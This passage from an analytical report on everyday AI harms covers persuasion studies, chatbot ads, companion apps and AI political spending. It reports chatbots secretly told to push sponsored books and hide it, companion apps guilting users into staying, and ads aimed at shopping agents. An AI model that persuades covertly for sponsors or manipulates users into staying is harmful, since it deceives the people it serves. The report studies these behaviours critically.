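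The gain also shrinks with time. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey people again four weeks later, but dropped the idea because the covert effect was so small. Hackenburg and colleagues did go back to 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. If the effect of the open conversation fades at the same rate as AI's did, about 14% of it will be left:

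| Share of voters who have the conversation | Gain the same day | Gain after several months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 points | 0.15 points |
| 25% | 5.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 10.5 points | 1.5 points |

These figures assume that voters are as easy to persuade as the people in the experiment, and that the other side has no chatbot of its own. Under those assumptions, the effect depends heavily on how many voters the chatbot reaches, which seems to be few at present. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, although congressional elections were weeks away. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. But much of this talk probably comes from people who follow politics closely, who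 tend to be the hardest to persuade.

A company that owns a chatbot could increase its reach by changing what people see before they type anything. Velez and colleagues did this in their study with a news digest and suggested topics, without forcing anyone to discuss politics. Campaigns also contact voters directly. They already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to answer the replies.

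The cost of running the AI is no longer much of an obstacle. At the prices of the small model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the AI's side of a 14-minute conversation would cost less than a cent, and a model 50 times as expensive would cost about ten cents. Getting people to talk for 14 minutes is much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 each for 14 minutes. A campaign can't normally pay voters to listen, and most people who receive a political text message have no reason to reply at length.

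A chatbot that people use every day could repeat its case, as Fox News could with regular viewers, so its influence might not depend on their remembering one conversation for months. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated open conversations add up. In an earlier part of their study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke favourably of it. About 60% of the effect remained three weeks later, so weekly conversations might build on one another. But the effects of the covert mentions showed no clear sign of building up over eight weeks.

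A campaign could instead hold its conversations in the last few days before a vote, so that the effect has little time to fade. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that this would work poorly in a contest between parties, because campaign contact usually stops changing minds that close to the vote. It is more likely to work in a referendum, where human campaigners can still shift the vote by a few points and an AI that says more might shift it further.

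## Whom AI persuades for: sponsors, owners and campaigns

Campaigns find it hard to get voters to talk to a chatbot, but the companies that own popular chatbots already have an audience. They can sell their users' attention to sponsors or use it to promote their own opinions.

### Steering readers towards a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much a sponsor could gain. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

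| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

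The right-hand column shows what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Neither moving from a search page to a chatbot nor putting the sponsored books first made much difference to how often people picked them. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, winning over about 47% of the people who would not have picked a sponsored book if the chatbot had merely shown it first. All five models were about equally persuasive.

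In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books in superlatives and connected them to what the reader had said she liked. They gave the other books an unenthusiastic sentence or a warning, and playing down those books predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. They rarely made up facts. These tactics may explain the effect, but the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the study can't show which one caused it.

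The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but this could be chance, as the data are compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of about 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable than one within a single experiment, because one group was recruited in January and the other three weeks later. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's advice. A label shows that somebody has paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot has played down the others.

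When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, and those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

At the end, participants could swap their book for $1. In each group, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than others. After the researchers explained the experiment and let people choose again, about one in seven of those in the persuasion groups who had kept their book gave it up. Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots had created genuine conviction seems too strong, because the average book cost $7.40 and most people preferred a dollar. They apparently didn't care much which book they got, and such people are easy to steer. Someone choosing a mortgage would have more reason to check the advice, but might also find it harder to judge.

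### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to American adults on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads do not influence the chatbot's answers, and advertisers do not see people's conversations. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* describes labelled ads that appear below the answer and that users can dismiss. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

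ChatGPT uses a language model to work out what the user wants from the whole conversation and run an auction among advertisers, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. A separate check is meant to keep ads out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

The number of advertisers on ChatGPT rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, so OpenAI has good reason to look for more advertising revenue.

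Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023, and Google puts them in its AI search results. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads.

If OpenAI follows its own rules, its ads should work more like the neutral placement in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than like the persuasion. The 61% figure is then better read as a measure of the incentive to let sponsors influence the answers. A company that did so could more than double the share of people who chose a sponsored product and charge advertisers accordingly. Few users would notice, and outsiders could not easily check without seeing the model's instructions.

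An auction favours whoever can pay most for a customer, often a large company, but it doesn't exclude small ones. One of OpenAI's measurement partners reported that 93% of the visitors a leather-goods seller got from ChatGPT ads were new to the seller. Such figures come from companies that earn their money from advertising, but they illustrate how paid promotion can help a newcomer compete with a famous brand.

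### Agents that do the buying

A shopping agent can search, choose and pay by itself, whereas a chatbot that recommends a book leaves the choice to the user. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of Americans made a purchase with some help from AI in December 2025, though a person probably still made the decision in most cases.

AI shopping agents may resist some kinds of advertising better than people do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' prices, ratings, labels and positions. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, but they favoured the top row and products that the store endorsed. A seller who used AI to tailor a product description to the buying model could also gain a substantial share of the market. Sellers therefore have a reason to aim their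 persuasion at the agent, and the customer never sees it.

Some advertisers already seem to be aiming ads at AI agents. A version of Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that TIME apparently prepared for agents begins with sponsored text about the Project Management Institute, including a claim that people with its certificate earn 16% more than others in their field. The code labels the text as an ad for agents, but a person who asks an agent to summarise the article may never see the label. It isn't known whether such ads work.

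An agent's maker could also take a commission from the shop, as some financial advisers do from the funds they recommend. The maker would then have a reason to make the agent choose the product that paid the highest commission, while the customer relied on the agent to compare products.

### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer users an artificial friend or partner, and earn more when people keep talking to it. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 goodbye messages to six popular apps. Roughly two in five replies included something that might keep the user there, such as a complaint about being left or a hint that the companion had something to show them. One of the six apps never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable.

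The researchers then tried such replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much conversation after the goodbye as a plain farewell. People stayed because they were curious, or annoyed and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactic could also cost a company money, since people who felt manipulated were more likely to say they would stop using the app. The experiments used short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they can't show how such replies affect a lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Such a person would presumably find it harder to leave.

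### Owners' opinions

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok kept repeating claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, had often made similar claims. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing the instructions.

A slant in answers to political questions is harder to notice. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, one of his favourite causes. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), an analysis by The New York Times, put 41 political questions to Grok under different sets of instructions. By that July, xAI's changes had moved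 Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The analysis shows that an owner can change what a chatbot tells people, but it didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Experiments suggest that a slanted AI can shift some people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant deliberately slanted to one side. The assistant affected what they wrote, and their opinions in a survey afterwards leaned the same way. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known policies and divide up a city's budget with help from a chatbot. Those with a slanted chatbot moved towards its side, even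 when it favoured the other party.

In the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, the slanted chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as far as the team's open argument over basic income did. The subject had already come up in all these experiments, but not in the team's eight weeks of covert argument. This difference also helps explain why covert selling worked so well. People who ask for a book want a recommendation and usually have no firm opinion about which one, whereas a request for help with a spreadsheet gives the chatbot no natural opportunity to discuss tax policy.

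An owner would therefore gain most from slanting answers on subjects that users raise themselves and know little about. Velez and colleagues expect AI companies to be more likely to push policies in which they have a stake than, say, a position on abortion. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether a data centre will raise her electricity bill, when the company that owns the chatbot may want to build one.

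### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors can also try to persuade voters by paying for campaigns. In the United States they do this mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related non-profits before the November 2026 midterms.

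The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It also aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), but barred its donations from being spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money.

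Sataua puts the super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Gage uses a different tracker and counts $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that wanted more regulation and $27.9 million from groups that wanted less.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and Leading the Future's money may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

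After that the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. The network's candidates for competitive House seats in Montana and North Carolina also lost, but its candidate in Florida's 25th district won.

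Win-loss records are a poor measure of what the money achieved. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that a committee can easily improve its record by backing people who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Losses are also hard to interpret, because a candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than whose money the candidate had. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and Gage found that the Democrats whom Public First supported won while most of its Republicans lost.

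Voters were also unreceptive. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56% of respondents in an exit poll called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Campaign Legal Center argues that such money drowns out ordinary voters, but voters made their views clear in these elections.

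The money may still have influenced politicians. White points out that much of a super PAC's power comes from lawmakers' fear of it, and if a senator drops a bill to avoid an expensive fight, that won't show up in the election results. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. Super PACs mostly pay for ordinary advertising, so 2026 tested the effect of the industry's spending rather than its chatbots' ability to persuade.

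### What a ruler would do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) argues that if persuasion became cheap and reliable, a government with no rival would do better to keep the public evenly divided than to build the largest possible majority for its policies.

In his model, an "elite" governs but needs majority support to act. Each year there are two possible policies, such as imposing a tariff or not, and events determine which one the elite wants, so it may want the tariff one year and free trade the next. The elite can pay to change the share of the public that supports the tariff, and doubling the change more than doubles the cost. If the public is split exactly in half, the elite can choose either policy.

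To see what follows, suppose that getting its way is worth £100 million a year to the elite, and that

cost of persuasion = £100 million × (percentage points moved ÷ 20)²

Moving opinion by 10 points then costs £25 million, and the elite will never pay to move it by more than 20 points to get the policy it wants for one year. The elite also thinks it is equally likely to want either policy next year, and it doesn't plan beyond that year.

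In the final year, the elite has no future to plan for. If public opinion is on the wrong side of 50%, and within 20 points of it, the elite moves opinion just to 50%. Moving it further would cost more and gain the elite nothing.

In the year before, the elite wants the tariff and 65% of the public supports it, so the elite doesn't need to campaign that year. But there is a 50% chance that next year it will want free trade and have to move opinion by 15 points, at a cost of £56 million. The expected cost of doing nothing is therefore £28 million. If it spends £6 million this year to reduce support for the tariff to 60%, next year's move would cost only £25 million, and the expected total would fall to about £19 million. The elite therefore does best to campaign against its own policy, though not hard enough to lose the majority. Over many years, the public gradually approaches an even split,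 which Kunievsky calls maximum polarisation.

The calculation changes if a rival elite, which always wants the opposite policy, takes over next year. If support for the tariff is at 65%, the rival can afford to bring it down to 50% whenever it wants free trade. The first elite can prevent this by spending £6 million now to raise support to 70%, because reversing the majority would then cost the rival as much as it would gain. Kunievsky calls this position a "semi-lock". The protection is only partial, because next year the first elite might want free trade and the rival the tariff.

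The table shows what happens to support for the tariff in this example, at the original cost and at a quarter of it.

| Support at the start | One elite, original cost | One elite, a quarter of the cost | Two rivals, original cost | Two rivals, a quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

As persuasion gets cheaper, a single elite can afford to sway even a public that largely agrees, and it starts to divide that public. With two rival elites, cheaper persuasion at first makes opinion more united, because each must build a bigger majority to be safe from the other. But if the cost keeps falling, a rival can eventually overturn even unanimous opinion, so no majority is safe. When Kunievsky simulated the rivalry over 600 periods, very cheap persuasion led to an even split in this case too.

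The argument is ingenious, but Kunievsky doesn't test it against any real government, and several of its assumptions look doubtful. It assumes that opinion doesn't change again after the elite has shifted it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of one conversation with an AI fades within months, and if people drift back to their old views, there is little point in paying this year to make next year's campaign cheaper. The argument also assumes that only the elite in power can persuade anyone, whereas in 2026 two networks with opposite aims were spending at the same time, and the public had strong views of its own. Kunievsky also uses "polarisation" to mean only an even split on one question, while acknowledging that other researchers use the word for hostility between groups. People can divide evenly over a tariff without hating each other.

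The assumption that matters most for AI companies is that the elite often changes its mind. Leading the Future wanted light regulation when it started in August 2025 and still wanted it in November 2026. If the elite in the example had only a 5% chance of wanting the opposite policy next year, it would reduce its own majority by less than one point. An elite whose aims are this stable has almost no reason to divide the public. If it faces a rival, it has even more reason to build a majority that the rival can't afford to overturn.

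## Whether the harms feed one another and whether they can be undone

A company that wants light regulation would get it more easily if voters had stopped checking what AI tells them and workers had become easy to replace. The everyday-harms argument is strongest if the harms reinforce one another in this way and the damage lasts. Gradual disempowerment depends on much the same feedback loop. A link between two harms counts here as measured if researchers have seen one lead to the other, plausible if they have seen only parts of the process, and speculative if it rests mainly on argument.

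### Does lost skill lower pay?

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980, but the inflation-adjusted pay of the two groups moved in opposite directions (Autor and Thompson, 2025, *Expertise*).

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
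| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people can do. Inventory clerks lost the harder tasks, such as working out prices, and were left with counting and stacking. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They judged how much expertise a task required by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were. This measure is rough but predicts pay fairly well.

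In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Ride-hailing apps also made it easier to become a driver without a taxi licence, so navigation explains only part of these changes.

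AI may be having a similar effect. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, ranked jobs in American service industries by how much of the work language models could do or speed up, then compared jobs at the 90th percentile with jobs at the 10th. By 2025, median hourly pay in the more exposed jobs had fallen 4.9% relative to the others, and by mid-2026 starting pay had fallen 10.8%. Employment had not detectably changed. Workers in the exposed jobs had also become over a quarter less likely to move straight to another employer.

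Employers can pay less when few workers leave over pay. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, pay that was 1% lower went with about 5.2% more departures before ChatGPT, but only 2.9% more afterwards. A standard formula converts these figures into the gap between what a worker produces and what she earns:

gap as a share of pay = 1 ÷ (2 × percentage rise in departures when pay is 1% lower)

The gap between workers' pay and the value they produce grows from 9.7% to 17.0% of pay, so a worker who earns £100 a day would be producing £117 of value instead of £110. These figures are implied by a formula, because Azar and colleagues couldn't observe what workers produced. They also didn't measure skill, and the same pattern would appear if firms wanted less of this kind of work. The estimate from government data shrinks to about a quarter without the weights used to make exposed and less exposed jobs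 comparable.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a different pattern in payroll records. Their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, updates their earlier study and finds that firms were still adjusting mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by cutting base pay. By June, the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs had reached 19%. Average pay for a job can also hide gains for some workers and losses for others. Freund and Mann apply a model of task-specific skills to office work and find that people who specialise in processing information lose pay, while those who are good at dealing with customers gain.

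Studies of earlier automation have measured a link from deskilled jobs to lower pay, and the same link is plausible for AI. The idea that workers' own loss of skill lowers their pay is still speculative, because an employer who always provides the software may never notice the loss or care about it.

The Economic Policy Institute's *The pressing threat to workers isn't AI, it's unbalanced employer power* again attributes workers' weak bargaining power to policy, not technology. But the two can act together. Union machinists, for example, kept their jobs while many non-union machinists lost theirs to the same computerised tools.

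Lower mobility could also cause further skill loss. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that loses output today whenever it gives work to someone who is worse at it than the AI. The firm has more reason to accept this loss if workers can change jobs, because they prefer employers who build their skills and so raise their future pay. If AI makes workers less mobile, as Azar and colleagues found, firms would have less reason to keep them in practice. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

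### Do people who lean on AI question it less?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They tested it in three experiments using puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A well-known puzzle of this kind is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

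In the first experiment, 359 people each worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

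In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right.

| Puzzles solved correctly | Without AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
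| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Pay and feedback raised the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But people who got both also did much better without AI, so a wrong answer still lowered their scores by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for people who got neither. In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, a 30-second limit lowered scores but hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice.

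"Surrender" is too strong a word for some of these cases. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and over half of the answers given without AI were wrong. Someone who first thought of 100 minutes and then saw the chatbot agree hadn't given up her own judgement. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the chatbot's effect.

Using the chatbot was also sensible on average. If people behave the same way however reliable it is,

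share correct = 71% × share of right AI answers + 32% × share of wrong AI answers

A chatbot that was right half the time therefore raised the average to about 51%, and one that was right more than about 36% of the time would still have helped. Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that relying on AI is not irrational in itself and that his puzzles don't fully represent everyday use. The rise in confidence from 65% to 77% should worry users more, because the chatbot was wrong half the time.

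People also become less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first of their five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. When people were shown the advice without asking for it, the share fell from 35% to 1%.

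In the experiment that measured confidence, AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately. But in the experiment with unrequested advice, those with money at stake declined to answer only 7% of questions, compared with 39% without AI. The experiments show what people do when AI is wrong and they can't easily tell, but not how often AI misleads people, because newer models could answer most of these questions.

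Measurements therefore show that people question less while an AI is answering. The everyday-harms argument also depends on people questioning less and less over time, and the evidence for that is mixed. In a month-long study of conversations about misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), agreeing with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% of people's behaviour. Questioning the AI rose from 12.8% to 17.7%, then fell to 15.6%, still higher than at the start. A growing habit of deference is plausible, but this study doesn't establish one.

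It is also plausible that deferring to AI makes people easier to manipulate. A sponsor who steers someone towards a bad product won't tell her afterwards that she chose wrongly, so she would lack the feedback that made Shaw and Nave's participants more careful.

### Does wealth protect itself?

A 2004 tax law gives the clearest example of the whole loop from wealth to political influence and back to wealth. It let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate than usual. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied 93 firms that had lobbied for the law and calculated that the firms saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they had spent on lobbying. Because the study chose a campaign that succeeded, the figure doesn't show what lobbying usually earns, but it does show that influence can cost very little compared with what it brings in.

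Evidence about policy in general is more disputed. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the views of different income groups with policy outcomes on 1,779 questions. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once they allowed for what the rich and organised interests wanted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine questions in ten. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

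The link has been measured in particular cases, such as the tax law, and is plausible for AI. The industry's political spending did badly in the 2026 elections, and some of the money came from people who wanted more regulation. But $180 million is a small sum for companies that invest hundreds of billions a year, and lobbying on a technical tax rule attracts less opposition than a ballot vote on a data centre. The idea that owners will protect their wealth by using AI itself to shape public opinion remains speculative. Kunievsky's model of an elite that persuades the public adds reasoning but no evidence.

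### How long the damage lasts

People who have lost a skill can usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables. A month later he could hardly recite them, but relearning them took about a fifth less time than learning them had. Work skills can still decline a lot without practice. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined studies of skill decay and found a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, with mental tasks fading more than physical ones.

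A profession has more trouble recovering a lost skill if the people who could teach it have gone. In the 2000s, the United States needed to make a secret material called Fogbank again to refurbish its nuclear warheads. The government's auditors reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency recovered the method, but doing so cost an extra $69 million and caused a delay of about a year. A firm that stops hiring trainees could face the same problem 20 years later, because people who were never trained would have to learn the skill from scratch.

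Displaced workers' earnings recover only partly. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass lay-offs in the 1980s. Five or six years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they would otherwise have done. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) added up such losses over 20 years for American men who had held their jobs for at least three years. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings, and those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' earnings.

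Young people who start work at a bad time seem to recover better. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, but that the gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten. This is encouraging for graduates whom AI has kept out of a first job, but recessions end, and the recovery depended on employers hiring again and on graduates moving to better firms.

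The concentration of wealth has also been reversed before, though very slowly. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) estimate that the richest 0.1% of American families owned about 25% of the country's wealth in 1929, 7% in 1978 and 22% in 2012. Other economists find a smaller rise since 1978. The fall took half a century that included the Great Depression, a world war and top income tax rates above 90%. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues have caused nearly all the large falls in inequality. If he is right, past falls give little reason to expect a peaceful one.

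Breaking up a company doesn't necessarily reduce its owner's fortune. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil into 34 companies. Their shares soared, and he became richer.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to steer AI towards uses that make workers' skills more valuable. One of the three tools they imagine for aircraft mechanics guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. Another suggests tests to a trained mechanic, does her paperwork and sets her practice problems. Both could get the plane flying again, but the first makes her training worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues count only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously good for workers, since even a tool that helps novices can cost experts their higher pay.

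They give several reasons why firms buy too little of the second kind. AI companies already specialise in selling automation, and start-ups build what those companies might want to buy. Many researchers see artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly all human work, as the field's highest goal. Employers may also automate to weaken a union, or to avoid paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere.

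Automating a job because its worker is paid more than she could earn elsewhere can make society poorer. Suppose a worker earns £120 a day but could earn and produce only £100 elsewhere, and a machine that does her job costs £110 a day. The firm gains £10 by replacing her, but she loses £20, so together they are £10 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that targeting such workers offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from American automation between 1980 and 2016.

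Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for policy:

| Direction | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending, which covers 43% of American health costs and 92% of school costs, to favour tools that support staff |
| Expertise in government | Set up a federal AI unit to advise other agencies |
| Research grants | Fund work on how people and AI can decide and learn well together |
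| Prizes | Let developers compete for public money instead of working to a fixed specification |
| Tax | Tax the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than equipment and software |
| Competition | Examine mergers more strictly and stop predatory pricing |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say, and limit intrusive monitoring |
| Protection of expertise | Give people more control over work that companies use to train AI |
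| Licensing | Let nurses, for instance, do more of what only doctors may do now |

Few of these have been tried for this purpose. The best precedent offered is a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to raise the share of American hospitals with electronic records from about 10% to nearly 100% within a decade. It shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it doesn't show that officials can pick technology that helps workers.

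Gans makes that objection in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill can lower the price of that skill. Universal education does the same, and nobody calls it anti-worker. He also thinks nobody can reliably predict which tools will help workers, and that the nine policies don't follow from any clear market failure. He is right about the definition but less convincing about the market failure. Replacing a worker at a loss to society is a clear market failure, and fairer taxes or a stronger voice for workers would address it directly.

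Another objection is that AGI would soon make such tools pointless. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is probably distant, and that planning as if it were certain would be foolish. They add that automation has to be almost flawless, whereas an assistant can be useful despite making mistakes. This last argument is weaker now that AI agents have begun to finish day-long tasks unaided, but it still holds for work that nobody can easily check or undo.

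### Assistants that hold back

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that AI should give feedback that makes users remember and think, and should sometimes encourage them to stop using it. Companies have taken small steps in this direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced learning modes in 2025 that ask questions instead of just giving answers, and OpenAI added reminders to take a break. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break.

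Bastani's school experiment suggests that hints can prevent much of the harm to learning, but the students there couldn't switch to an ordinary chatbot. Outside a classroom, a student in a hurry can turn the learning mode off or open another app, and the students most tempted to do so probably need the learning mode most. Companies also have little commercial reason to make students use it. Chalkidis and Søgaard therefore also call for regulation and public information campaigns.

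### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to choose something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It has been in effect since 2 February 2025, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover have been possible since August 2025. Many member states missed the deadline to appoint the authorities that would enforce it.

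The requirement of significant harm makes the ban narrow. The chatbot that secretly steered readers towards sponsored books probably met every other condition, but choosing the wrong $7 book does little harm. A million such nudges could be worth a lot to a sponsor without seriously harming any one person. Regulators might have a stronger case against a companion app that kept a suicidal user talking. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. Labels may not protect readers either, since "Sponsored" labels barely changed what they chose. But a broader ban could prohibit a doctor's chatbot from urging patients to stop smoking.

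### Competition and taxes

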